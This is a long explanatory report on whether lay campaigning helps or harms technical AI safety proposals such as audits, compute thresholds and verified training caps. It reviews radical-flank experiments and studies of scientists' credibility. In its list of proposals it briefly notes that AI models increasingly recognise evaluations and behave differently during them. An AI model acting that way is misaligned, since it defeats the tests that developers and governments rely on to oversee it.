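# Does lay advocacy help or harm the credibility of technical AI safety proposals?

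## What would it mean for lay advocacy to help or harm a technical proposal?

Lay advocacy is public campaigning by non-specialists, from petitions and lobbying to protest and civil disobedience. Researchers who propose technical measures against severe AI risks disagree about whether it helps them. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, the AI policy researcher and writer Anton Leicht argued that a popular movement would tie serious organisations to "perceived crackpot protesters" and squander the standing that AI safety experts already have. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an April 2026 article on the AI news site Transformer, argues the opposite, that experts have tried working behind closed doors and failed, and that they need a much broader base.

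The two sides are partly arguing about different outcomes. A campaign can make a proposal well known without making anyone trust it, and legislatures pass many measures that few voters have heard of.

### What the researchers propose

A technical proposal is a policy measure whose design depends on specialist knowledge. People can support a ban on nuclear tests without that knowledge, but governments will trust the ban only if someone can tell an underground explosion from an earthquake on a seismograph. Six such proposals come up repeatedly in the AI safety coalition, meaning the researchers, policy organisations, campaign groups and legislators who have pressed for measures against severe AI risks since 2023.

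- Model evaluations are tests of what an AI model can do, including dangerous things such as helping with a cyberattack. Companies and governments lean on them when they decide about releases, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international panel's review of the evidence, although models increasingly recognise a test and behave differently in it.
- A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a rule starts to apply. The Illinois law SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, covers developers who use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, as American Legal Blogger reports.
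- A published safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out the tests it will run and the precautions it will add as its models become more capable. At least 12 companies had one by November 2025, by the count in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). California's SB 53 obliges the largest developers to produce one, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?*
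- Incident reporting means telling the authorities when something goes badly wrong. Illinois allows 72 hours, or 24 if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).
- In an outside audit, an independent firm checks whether a developer is keeping to the rules. Illinois will require one every year from 2028, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent.
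- Verified limits on training are international caps on how large a model anyone may build, together with some means of catching cheats.

A short demand for verified limits can require a lot of engineering. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of such a cap into three jobs. Inspectors must check that known chips are not used for anything forbidden, track every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, and find any chips that a country has hidden. The scheme fails first at finding hidden chips. Satellites reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 high-end chips, but they may miss smaller ones. The cap therefore gets harder to enforce as developers learn to build dangerous models with less hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds the task of checking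 that model evaluation results are authentic. People can call for a pause without knowing any of this, but those who draft the treaty need to know it.

### Credibility, support, salience, adoption

Credibility is how far an audience judges a source to be competent, honest and well-intentioned, and communication researchers ask about each of these separately. In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) gave about 1,000 Dutch adults a short text by a fictitious professor on replacing garden tiles with plants. Some read a neutral version, and others read one in which he told everybody to get rid of their tiles. Readers then rated him on nine seven-point statements, three each on competence (expert, competent, intelligent), integrity (trustworthy, honest, sincere) and goodwill (sensitive, concerned about society, caring about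 society). The campaigning professor scored slightly higher overall, with the largest difference on sensitivity and none on expertise. His readers felt no more called to do anything about their gardens than those who read the neutral text.

The effect is small, the subject is uncontroversial, and the professor did his own campaigning, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when protesters take up an expert's cause. It does show that perceived goodwill can change while perceived competence does not, and that neither has to change what people do.

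Support is the share of people who favour a measure when asked. It is high for AI rules in general. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security, even if they slowed progress. Salience is how much attention an issue gets and how much it affects people's political choices, and it can be low even when support is high. Transformer reports that in a 2025 Seismic Foundation poll on people's worries about AI, existential risk (human extinction or something close to it) came last in every demographic group. Adoption is whether a government or company puts the measure into force, and in what form.

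An invented case may help to keep these apart. Some university researchers draft a state bill that would require a yearly outside audit of AI developers. Voters like the idea and never think about it. A campaign group then takes the bill up, blocks a bridge at rush hour, and tells the television cameras that unaudited AI will kill everyone by Christmas. The figures, which are made up, might look like this:

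| | Before the campaign | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who think the researchers are honest | 60% | 51% |
| Voters who favour audits | 70% | 68% |
| Voters who name AI among the issues that decide their vote | 2% | 9% |
| The bill | Stuck in committee | Law, with an audit every three years |

People could read the same table correctly and still disagree about whether the campaign helped. A researcher who cares about her reputation would say it hurt, while the senator who sponsored the bill would be delighted. Someone who thinks an audit every three years is worthless, because a new model comes out every few months, might say the campaign used up the one chance of getting a good law.

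### Whose opinion counts

The senator and the researcher also answer to different people. At least four audiences matter, and a campaign can gain credibility with one while losing it with another.

Pollsters measure public opinion, and legislators watch public advocacy for what it reveals about that opinion. Leicht argues persuasively that politicians respond to a movement of 5,000 people because they are betting that it reflects a much wider mood, not because they want those 5,000 votes. If they conclude that somebody paid to assemble the movement, they lose their reason to make that bet, which is why he emphasises astroturfing, the practice of presenting a funded or organised campaign as spontaneous public feeling. Legislators also rely on experts for credibility. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a congresswoman asked how many more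 engineers and scientists at the leading AI companies would have to give warning before Congress regulated the industry.

Officials write the rules and run the agencies, and they have more reason than voters to care where advice comes from. According to Leicht, senior people in the Trump administration already trace the funding of AI safety groups and readily dismiss input they can link to the field's big funders. Fellow researchers, the fourth audience, decide who gets hired, published and invited. Van Sebille and colleagues note that fear of reprimands from institutes or peers keeps many climate scientists from speaking out.

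### Inside game and outside game

Advocates who address different audiences use different methods. Those who play the inside game seek change through expert advice and private access. They take jobs in AI companies, advise ministers, or comment on drafts. Those who play the outside game use public pressure.

AI safety began almost entirely among insiders. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, from late 2025, credits them with transparency rules in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, a British government institute that hired technical staff from the leading labs to evaluate models, and testing requirements in the European Union's AI Act. Then President Trump rescinded the order, and the EU began to dilute and delay its act. Advocates of public campaigning take these setbacks as their best evidence, since no group of voters was ready to punish either government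 for them.

Outsiders have so far held marches, gone on hunger strike outside company offices and run petitions. Public campaigning can be combined with lobbying. Joseph Miller, who leads the campaign group PauseAI UK, gave the publication Transformer the example of the British abolitionists, who lobbied Parliament while building popular support. The abolitionists took two decades to end the slave trade, and many AI researchers think they have less time than that.

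### How a campaign could help

Lay advocacy can most obviously help a technical proposal by drawing attention to the risk it addresses. Gabriel Alfour, who devised the lobbying plan of the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026) that most lay people and policymakers have never heard of extinction risk from AI, so organisations that worry about respectability are trying to persuade people whom nobody has yet informed. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues were less hopeful about that message, judging that it had produced no sustained mobilisation. Ten months later the message did produce a surge in support. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, reports that tens of thousands of people signed up with Pause AI UK within days in September 2026, after news of AI agents hacking companies and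 a public warning from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic. The group's first protest, in 2023, had two people at it. In this case an expert drew attention to the risk and the lay campaign gained supporters as a result, which is the reverse of what either side usually describes.

A campaign can also turn scattered opinion into a constituency, a group of voters whom politicians expect to reward or punish them on an issue. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strip a federal moratorium on state AI laws from a bill, and Leicht himself thinks they did so because they believed the popular opposition was genuine. Coalition-builders want more of this opposition, and want it organised. Unions and religious groups have members who vote, and some, including the American Federation of Teachers, signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside ControlAI and PauseAI.

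Moderates can also look more reasonable by contrast with their movement's radical flank, the part whose tactics or demands are more extreme than those of the rest. Experiments have found this contrast effect under some conditions, and Leicht grants it where the audience can see that the moderates are a separate group.

Finally, lay people sometimes know things that officials have missed. Transformer lists some of the people AI already harms most, such as women whose faces appear in faked sexual images and content moderators in Nairobi who look at traumatic material for a couple of dollars an hour. It notes that very few of them are in the AI safety field. If engineers designed an incident-reporting scheme without asking such people, it would probably leave out some incidents.

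### How it could do harm

Guilt by association is the opposite of the contrast effect. The audience judges moderates or experts by the conduct of radicals it believes are on their side. Leicht thinks AI safety is unusually vulnerable to this because few outsiders know the field, so whatever they see first will define it for them. Shared funders also make it harder to claim that the protesters are a separate group.

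Exaggerated claims do a different sort of damage because they can discredit the proposal itself. Campaigns need short messages, which can leave out the conditions attached to a technical proposal. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would bring in passionate people with a bad grasp of the facts, citing the quarrel over how much water data centres use. If a campaign's most prominent claim turns out to be false, legislators have an excuse to ignore its sound ones.

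Partisan labelling happens when people come to associate a measure with one party, so that the other party's voters reject it without reading it. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that this had happened to climate change and that AI campaigners must avoid it. Such labels are already in use. Welborn (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, mocked a small protest on the conservative blog HotAir, and the headline also contains a charge of astroturfing.

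Lay advocacy can also crowd out a technical proposal, when a simpler or more popular demand displaces the measure that experts designed. This harm is harder to notice because it can look like success. Leicht argues that much AI policy satisfies the wish for regulation without making anything much safer, and a politician under pressure will take whichever bill is easiest to explain. He adds that useful measures change as the technology does, so a movement that had marched for a limit of 10^25 operations would now be stuck with an unworkable demand that its members saw as a matter of principle. Against this, Transformer argues that extinction risk is already at the bottom of the public's list of concerns, so policymakers may never consider it unless it is raised alongside other issues.

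Movement capture means that other causes take over a campaign from its founding one. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, planned for 20 October 2026, shows how hard it is to tell capture from coalition. Its partners included two groups that campaign on extinction risk, Evitable and Stop the AI Race, alongside National Nurses United, the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement and Food & Water Watch. An organiser could see that list as a constituency, while a sceptic could see it as the end of the original cause. The wording of the demand is a better guide than the list. The walkout's slogan was "Freeze AI Now", whereas Stop the AI Race had asked company heads to commit to a pause if every other major lab credibly did the same. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026), the novelist Robin Sloan wrote that he joined that march because the demand was so exact, and that he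 would have stayed away from one about "AI BAD".

### Where experts end and lay people begin

Sloan is clearly a lay person, but many of the people around him were harder to classify. In *Michael Trazzi's quick takes*, Michaël Trazzi, the organiser, announced three researchers for that July 2026 march: Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the computer scientist David Krueger, and Will Fithian, a professor at Berkeley. Trazzi is also a former AI researcher, according to the Human Rights Research Center. He relayed an estimate that about half of the participants came from groups opposed to data centres.

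The freeze campaign of the 1980s was just as mixed. Randall Forsberg wrote its short founding statement in 1980. She had worked at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, done graduate work at MIT, and gone on to direct a think tank on defence and disarmament. In an interview for WGBH's television history *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, she described the think tank as a source of objective information for activists. Her proposal asked both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. It attracted other specialists, including Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel of Princeton, who wrote about it in *Physics Today*.

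It makes most sense to call a campaign lay when most of the people in it have no training in the subject, even if an expert wrote its demands or speaks at its rallies. A researcher who speaks at a rally makes the campaign look more competent, but she also takes on some of its reputation, including any damage done by its worst placards.

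## Do radical groups make moderate ones look better or worse?

The sociologist Herbert Haines studied this question in the American civil rights and Black Power movements, and other researchers have adopted his term, the radical flank effect. His encyclopedia entry *Radical Flank Effects* describes how outsiders' reactions to radicals can improve or damage moderates' reputation and increase or reduce their influence. Radicalism is relative, because it depends on how legitimate an outside audience finds a group's aims, language and tactics. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, notes that Haines counted even Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference as radical compared with the NAACP.

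Haines's main evidence was that white donors gave more to moderate Black organisations as radical ones became prominent, and he concluded that the expected white backlash had not come. He also noted that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 met old demands of the NAACP and the National Urban League, so officials had apparently chosen moderate demands over radical ones. A reviewer of his book for Southern Changes could not tell how Haines had decided which organisations to include. The reviewer names the Black Panthers among the groups whose threat of violence supposedly helped the moderates, but the Panthers cannot have helped win either law, because Huey Newton and Bobby Seale founded them in October 1966, after Congress had passed both.

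This work led to two opposite predictions. Radical groups would either help moderate ones through a contrast effect or hurt them through guilt by association, which psychologists call assimilation.

Historical cases can't easily show whether radical groups help or hurt moderate ones. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, point out that radicals may turn to extreme tactics because the moderates are already winning. The extremism would then look like the cause of a success that came before it. *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) lists field studies with mixed results. An unexpected riot in Barcelona reduced support for the anti-austerity movement, and the Green Party won fewer votes where environmental sabotage had happened nearby. But conservatives living near a mixture of peaceful and violent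 Black Lives Matter protests in 2020 seemed more favourable to the protesters' main policy goals. Experiments can avoid confusing cause and effect in this way because researchers decide who reads about which protest.

### What extreme protest costs the protesters

Extreme tactics fairly clearly make the people who use them less popular. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments, three of them preregistered. The participants, 3,399 in all according to Psyciencia, read about either moderate or extreme protests by movements that included animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion. Extreme protests were those that people see as harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. They lowered support for the movement, even among natural sympathisers, according to *Extreme action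 costs popular support for protest movements, new study finds* (2020). Readers thought the actions immoral, felt less connection with the protesters and identified with them less. The dilemma arises because extreme protests also attract attention.

It is less settled whether the cause suffers along with the protesters. Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025), in *Worth the Risk?*, showed 1,698 people in Germany one of three invented news reports about a climate protest near the transport ministry in Berlin. The activists either stood in a park, blocked the street beside it, or blocked the street and were attacked by a driver. Average support for the action, on an 11-point scale, was 8.0 for the park, 5.9 for the blockade and 5.6 for the blockade with the attack. Support for the activists' demands was about the same in all three.

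Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes a similar test that Jarren Nylund and colleagues ran with 178 Australian students and 511 British adults. Participants thought less of activists who blockaded and spray-painted a building than of activists who held placards. But in the British sample, where the researchers asked more detailed questions, the extreme protest also raised participants' concern about climate change and their intention to act on it.

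A much larger French experiment contradicts both. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* tested how a representative sample of 8,001 citizens reacted to four protests: a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport and damage to infrastructure. Compared with a control group, people who read about the extreme protests were less supportive of the activists, less willing to join the climate movement, and less favourable to policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. These effects were larger for more extreme protests.

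Differences between the samples may explain some of the disagreement. The French sample was representative and nearly five times the size of the German one. Joly and colleagues recruited the German sample through social media and an email list, and it was 67% male and leaned left. The German participants also already had firm ideas about climate activists. Of those who read about the protest in the park, 23% afterwards said the activists had blocked the street.

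### Moderates beside radicals

None of this shows what happens to a moderate group in the same movement. Simpson and colleagues ran the first experiments on this, with 2,772 participants. Each participant read about one group and then about a moderate group. The researchers varied the first description and kept the second identical, so any difference in how participants rated the moderate group came from the first description.

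The researchers also separated radical agendas from radical tactics, which usually go together in real movements. In the animal rights experiment, 1,116 participants first read about a group that wanted either better conditions on factory farms or a complete end to the human use of animals. The group used either moderate tactics (marches and teach-ins) or radical ones (blocking traffic, pouring blood and entrails over streets and delivery trucks, and in some cases advocating violence against farmers). Combining the two agendas with the two sets of tactics gave four versions. Participants then read about People Against Cruelty to Animals, which held peaceful demonstrations. On a seven-point scale, support for it averaged 5.25 among people who had read about radical tactics and 5.01 among those who had read about moderate ones.

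The climate experiment (1,656 participants) had the same structure. The radicals damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars, while the moderates lobbied, petitioned and used scientific research to advise communities. Support for the moderates, on a 100-point scale, was higher after radical tactics (73.15) than after moderate ones (69.31). Willingness to sign the moderates' petition or go to their event was also higher after radical tactics (53.13 compared with 48.88).

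The moderates' gains are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation in each experiment. In the animal rights experiment, support for the radicals fell from 3.94 to 2.99 when they used radical tactics, a drop about four times as large as the moderates' gain.

A radical agenda reduced support for the radicals even more, from 4.46 to 2.53, but it had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. The researchers suspect that outsiders trust actions more than words. A group's tactics are things it has done, whereas its agenda is often careful self-presentation. The lack of effect on moderates is a problem for campaigners who hope to shift the Overton window, the range of policies that people consider acceptable, by asking for something extreme so that a modest request sounds reasonable. A group that marches peacefully for a total ban on advanced AI is radical only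 in its agenda, so this evidence suggests it would do little to make a group that wants audits more popular.

The breakdown by version is also less encouraging than the averages. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics helped the moderates when the radicals' agenda was moderate (4.90 to 5.32) but hardly at all when the agenda was radical too (5.12 to 5.17). The difference between these gains narrowly missed statistical significance, and the climate experiment showed a weaker form of the same pattern. Real radical flanks mostly resemble the version with both a radical agenda and radical tactics, where the gain was smaller.

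Simpson and colleagues attribute the gains to contrast. Readers who had just met radical tactics saw the moderates as less radical, identified with them more, and so supported them more. The researchers admit that their design favours this result, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession. Someone who sees a blockade on the news and hears a moderate on the radio months later may remember only that climate activists are a nuisance. Even in the experiment, radical tactics had a negative direct effect on support for the moderates once the researchers accounted for readers' beliefs about how popular the moderates were with other people.

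### Attempts to repeat the result

Dasch and colleagues ran two studies that added a condition in which both groups were violent, to test whether comparison with a peaceful group changes support for a violent one. The scenario in the British study (485 participants) was a student protest against a university's cuts to sustainable catering. Support for the peaceful group, PlanetVeg, was 3.36 out of 7 when the other group was also peaceful, and 4.12 when the other group harassed people and injured a security guard. Support for the violent group was not significantly lower when the other group was peaceful than when both were violent.

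In the American study (455 participants), about a campaign against fracking in Utah, the results were reversed. Support for the moderates rose from 3.56 to 3.83, which was not statistically significant, while support for the violent group fell from 2.70 beside another violent group to 1.91 beside a peaceful one. Readers who already sympathised with the environmental cause did favour the moderates more when radicals were present. In the British study, readers rated PlanetVeg as slightly more extreme beside the violent group (2.32 against 2.08) but still supported it more, which does not fit the contrast explanation.

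Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the British study with 127 Americans and found practically no effect. He chose his sample size to detect a gain as large as the British one, half a standard deviation, and his result makes a gain that large unlikely among Americans. His sample was too small to rule out a gain as small as the one Simpson and colleagues measured, which would take about 1,600 participants to detect with 80% probability. The French researchers had five times that many and found no evidence that extreme protest helped a moderate climate group. In Germany, road blockades did not change people's feelings about Fridays for Future, the school strike movement.

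An Austrian experiment, *They're going too far*, suggests one reason for the mixed results. Researchers showed 1,407 adults a moderate climate group that either endorsed the radicals' actions or distanced itself from them. Radicals increased support for the moderate group only when it distanced itself. The table gives the results for moderates, in standard deviations where available.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect on support for the moderate group |
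|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | 1,116, US | Up 0.14 |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | 1,656, US | Up 0.14 |
| Dasch and colleagues, catering | 485, UK | Up 0.50 |
| Dasch and colleagues, fracking | 455, US | Up 0.16, not significant |
| Kane, catering | 127, US | Up 0.03, not significant |
| Joly and colleagues, road blockade | 1,698, Germany | No significant change |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | 8,001, France | No evidence of a gain |
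| *They’re going too far* | 1,407, Austria | Up, if the moderates distance themselves |

No row shows a loss for the moderates, which is evidence against the strongest fears of guilt by association. But people in France became less willing to join the movement and less favourable to its policies, so radicals can damage a movement's prospects even when they don't hurt its moderate group.

A 2025 systematic review of flank effects by Chamberlain and Madsen, as summarised in the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, found that radicals can strengthen or weaken moderates. Many studies show a benefit, but harm is more likely when the radicals are violent. In the experiments, however, violence involving stones, bottles and an injured guard did the moderates no harm. The difference may lie in how people learn about the groups. Participants in the experiments read a clear paragraph about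 each of two named organisations, whereas people who live near a riot get no such description, and the movement's opponents have an incentive to tell them that the two groups are the same.

Moderates can respond by publicly separating themselves from radicals. *Are You One of Those Women?* (McCammon, Bergner and Arch, 2015) describes how this worked in Texas, where organised women sought an Equal Legal Rights Amendment from the late 1950s to the early 1970s. Conflict inside the movement let one group set itself apart from another, which helped it win its political goals. This gives some support to Leicht's condition for the contrast effect, that the audience can see that the moderates are a separate group. The moderates may have to create that separation themselves and strain some friendships in doing so.

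### The M25 blockade

The best-known evidence from a real campaign concerns Just Stop Oil, a British group that wanted the government to stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. From 7 to 11 November 2022, its activists climbed the gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance and had the polling company YouGov survey 1,741 people on 4 November. YouGov contacted the same people again from 14 November, and 1,415 replied. The study later appeared in a journal as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024).

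Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. By itself, that increase is weak evidence that radical groups help moderate ones, because the COP27 climate summit ran from 6 to 18 November and was widely covered in the news. Support for climate policies rose in the same fortnight, and the researchers attribute most of that rise to the summit.

They therefore looked at changes within individuals. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth (p = 0.007) and to identify with it more (p = 0.004). Increased awareness was not associated with increased support for climate policies. The researchers take this as a sign that the summit did not cause the link, since a general surge of interest in the climate should have raised support for climate policies too.

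A reader of Social Change Lab's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned the measure of awareness. In the second survey, 92% of people claimed to have heard of Just Stop Oil, up from 87%. The reader argued that people answering surveys like to agree and to seem well informed, so the study might have picked up a wish to look knowledgeable about the environment, which would also lead people to say they support Friends of the Earth. The researchers' reply made the problem look worse, because about 60% of respondents had also claimed to have heard of fictional organisations included as a check, compared with about 20% in an earlier survey about another protest group.

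The 92% is therefore nearly useless as a measure of how many people knew the group. The finding about Friends of the Earth is more reliable because it compares each person's answers across two surveys, so equal exaggeration in both cancels out. Exaggeration would not cancel out if people exaggerated more the second time because they had seen the names in the first questionnaire. The study also had no comparison group that missed the protest, and YouGov asked about the radical and moderate organisations one after the other, which again makes respondents more likely to contrast them.

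The benefits were also narrow. Awareness of Just Stop Oil was not related to willingness to sign a petition, donate or attend an event for Friends of the Earth. There were weak signs of polarisation, as greater awareness was associated with less support for climate policies among people who had initially felt little affinity with Friends of the Earth. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) write in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* that surveys around real events have supported the flank effect only "to a very small extent".

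### A hundred real articles

Most of the experiments used invented protests, which tend to be neater than real ones. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports preliminary results from a trial that used real news coverage. The researchers collected every mainstream British news article about a disruptive environmental protest over the two years to October 2025 and drew 100 at random, with widely read articles more likely to be chosen. In the trial, 2,573 people each read one article and 649 read none.

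Among people who read no article, 13% named the environment as one of the country's top problems. Reading an article raised this by 13 points. Average support for three environmental policies, such as phasing out new petrol and diesel cars by 2035, rose by 3 points from 47%, while the share of people who saw themselves as environmentalists fell by 5 points from 54%. The write-up gives these changes as percentages, but they must be percentage points, because a rise from 13% to under 15% would be too small for these samples to detect. Intentions to act and concern about climate change did not measurably change. What the activists had done and how the newspaper covered it made little difference.

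The researchers lean towards calling the activism beneficial on balance, because they think policy support matters more than identity. Of the twelve colleagues they asked, six agreed, one disagreed and five thought the question too uncertain to call. Their trial did not include a moderate group, so it is only indirect evidence about the flank effect. It does suggest that disruptive protest can raise an issue's salience while making people less willing to identify as someone who cares about it. One article has a small effect, and nobody knows whether such effects add up over years of coverage or fade quickly.

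### Officials and expert proposals

All of these researchers questioned members of the public, mostly about groups. Dasch and colleagues defined support as readiness to join a group's protests, give it money or share its posts. That measure suits a movement that needs members, but a researcher who has designed an audit regime needs a committee's staff to believe that the audits would catch problems. The staff could believe this even if they disliked everyone who marches for the regime.

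People can know about a group without knowing what it proposes. Berglund and colleagues surveyed 250 people in July 2023 and found that 83% had heard of Just Stop Oil. Only 17 of the 250 could describe its demand reasonably accurately, even though the demand was a single sentence and far simpler than a compute threshold.

Officials may not react as the public does. Walton College's *The Business and Politics of Radical Protest* reports that some scholars think extreme activists give politicians and regulators who want to resist change an easy strawman. Officials who want to act might find the same activists useful, because they make a moderate settlement look like a way out. Grandy and Hiatt (2023), among the few to study regulators directly, argue in *The Radical Flank Revisited* that how effective activism is depends on how much discretion a regulator has.

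Researchers could show legislative staff the same audit proposal by the same scientist, after a report of either a peaceful march or a blockade by campaigners who quote her. They could then ask the staff whether she seems competent and honest, whether her figures are right, and whether they would recommend her bill. None of the experiments above comes close to this, and professional staff are much harder to recruit than people who answer online surveys for a small fee.

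## Do experts lose credibility when they campaign?

When an expert campaigns in person, people may judge her conduct as well as her cause. Researchers have run at least eight experiments on how audiences react, most of them involving climate scientists, and the results range from a slight gain in credibility to a loss of more than a third.

### Recommending a policy

In the best-known experiment, from 2014, John Kotcher of George Mason University and his colleagues recruited a nationally representative sample of 1,235 Americans, according to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*. Each participant read a short biography of a fictional scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of six Facebook posts in which he promoted an interview he had given. The mildest post reported that atmospheric carbon dioxide had passed 400 parts per million. In others he discussed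 the risks and benefits of several policies, called for unspecified action, or asked for either limits on emissions from coal-fired power plants or more nuclear power plants.

Only the nuclear post lowered Dr Wilson's credibility, a co-author reports in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, and Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests* describes the loss as slight. The researchers think the issue matters more than the act of advocating. The coal post was as specific as the nuclear one but did not lower his credibility, which counts against PsyPost's conclusion that Americans object to specific recommendations rather than general ones. Conservatives rated Dr Wilson lower whichever post they read, so avoiding policy may not help a scientist keep conservative readers.

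Some of the same researchers then varied how controversial the recommendation was. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) gave 2,453 Americans an extract from a newspaper article by Dr Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Some read only about the dangers, while others also read a mild or controversial proposal. For flu, the mild proposal was a law requiring hand-washing notices in restaurants and public buildings, and the controversial one was a compulsory yearly flu jab for every American.

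According to their 2019 *Correction*, proposing compulsory vaccination lowered his credibility by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The controversial proposal on severe weather raised it by 0.26 points, and those on marijuana and climate change made no significant difference. None of the mild proposals significantly lowered his credibility, and those on severe weather and climate change raised it by 0.28 and 0.30 points.

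Controversy can't be the whole explanation, because readers thought the climate proposal nearly as controversial as the compulsory jab (3.51 and 3.64 out of 5). Their beliefs about Dr Wilson's motives fit the results better. Readers became more likely to think he was trying to persuade people whatever he proposed, but that belief did not lower his credibility on any topic. People who thought he wanted to serve the public rated him as more credible. Readers of the compulsory jab proposal doubted this motive more than those who read only about the dangers of flu, while readers of either severe weather proposal doubted it less. But Beall and colleagues measured motives and credibility in the same questionnaire, so people who hated the idea of a compulsory jab may have marked him down on everything.

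In the Dutch experiment by van Sebille and colleagues, goodwill also accounts for most of the credibility gained by the professor who campaigned against garden tiles. That gain was statistically significant only when the researchers pooled the versions of each text that had a bar chart with those that had a photo. Even on garden tiles, readers were slightly divided. People who worried less about the climate tended to find the campaigning professor less credible than the neutral one, while people who worried more tended to find him more credible.

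Expressing emotion does not seem to harm experts' credibility in itself. *Narratives of Hope and Concern* describes an American experiment with 882 people in which climate scientists who showed their feelings or told personal stories did not lose a significant amount of credibility.

### Honest but not neutral

Experts who take sides can seem less objective without seeming less honest. In *Majority of German citizens, US citizens and climate scientists support policy advocacy*, Cologna, Knutti and colleagues (2020) surveyed 884 members of the public in Germany and the United States. Open support for climate policies made scientists seem less objective to respondents, but not less trustworthy or honest.

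The nine ratings that Kotcher, Beall and van Sebille used do not include objectivity, so their experiments would have missed any loss of it. For technical proposals, that loss may matter most. A legislator can think a researcher who campaigns is honest and public-spirited and still not want that researcher deciding which AI models have passed a safety test.

Most people approve of advocacy by scientists in principle. Scientific American's *The Public Wants Scientists to Be More Involved in Policy Debates* reports that 70% of Germans and 74% of Americans in the same survey said climate scientists should advocate specific policies. Only 59% of the American scientists agreed. Public support fell to 51% in Germany and 62% in the United States when the question named carbon taxes, and most people did not want climate scientists to join political protests.

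People's trust in an expert also depends on whether she is doing the job they thought she had. Beall and colleagues describe an experiment by Rabinovich, Morton and Birney in which a persuasive message increased trust if the researchers had first led the audience to think that climate scientists aim to persuade, but reduced trust if the audience thought that climate scientists aim to inform. Campaigning should therefore do more damage to the credibility of experts whose job is to be impartial.

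Some scientists who advise governments fear that campaigning will damage their credibility. *Exploring advocacy and activism of Dutch government climate researchers* (Koppelaar, van Eck and van Sebille, 2026) is based on interviews with 14 people at institutes that advise the Dutch government. After one posted on LinkedIn about going to a climate march, a colleague warned them, and they now delete their posts after a while. A department head told another to tone things down because of too much overlap with the institute's work. Some feared missing a promotion. Staff at a government institute that tests AI models would presumably feel similar pressure, which experiments on the general public can't detect.

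### Marches and arrests

Kotcher's team did not test rallies or civil disobedience. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that Simon Donner, a scientist at the University of British Columbia, welcomed their findings but warned that nobody should take them as permission to say or do anything they like. Later studies of scientists who protest have had conflicting results.

In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) gave 2,856 Americans a news report about a protest against offshore oil drilling. The protest was either a legal march or an act of civil disobedience that ended in arrests. In some versions an environmental scientist, Dr Alex Fraser, endorsed the protest, in others he joined it, and in the rest no scientist appeared.

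Trust in environmental scientists in general was much the same in all versions. The data were about 38 times more likely if Dr Fraser's involvement made no difference to that trust than if it made one, which is strong evidence by the researchers' standard. The involvement also did not change readers' views on expanding offshore drilling or how much of a possible $100 prize they pledged to environmental groups.

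The evidence about Dr Fraser's own reputation is weaker. Readers trusted him about equally whether he endorsed the protest or joined it, and if anything slightly more when he joined. But the researchers asked about him only in versions where he backed the protest, so they could not compare him with a scientist who had stayed out of it.

In *Navigating the Credibility Risks of Environmental Scientists' Activism*, participants read profiles of climate scientists, some of whom described themselves as activists. In the first study (491 participants), participants saw a scientist who took part in conventional activism as slightly less competent and more hypocritical than one who did public science communication, but the activist was no less persuasive. In the second (636 participants), they saw a scientist who took part in civil disobedience as less competent and more hypocritical than one who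 only taught and did research. As predicted, they also had less trust in the activist's field.

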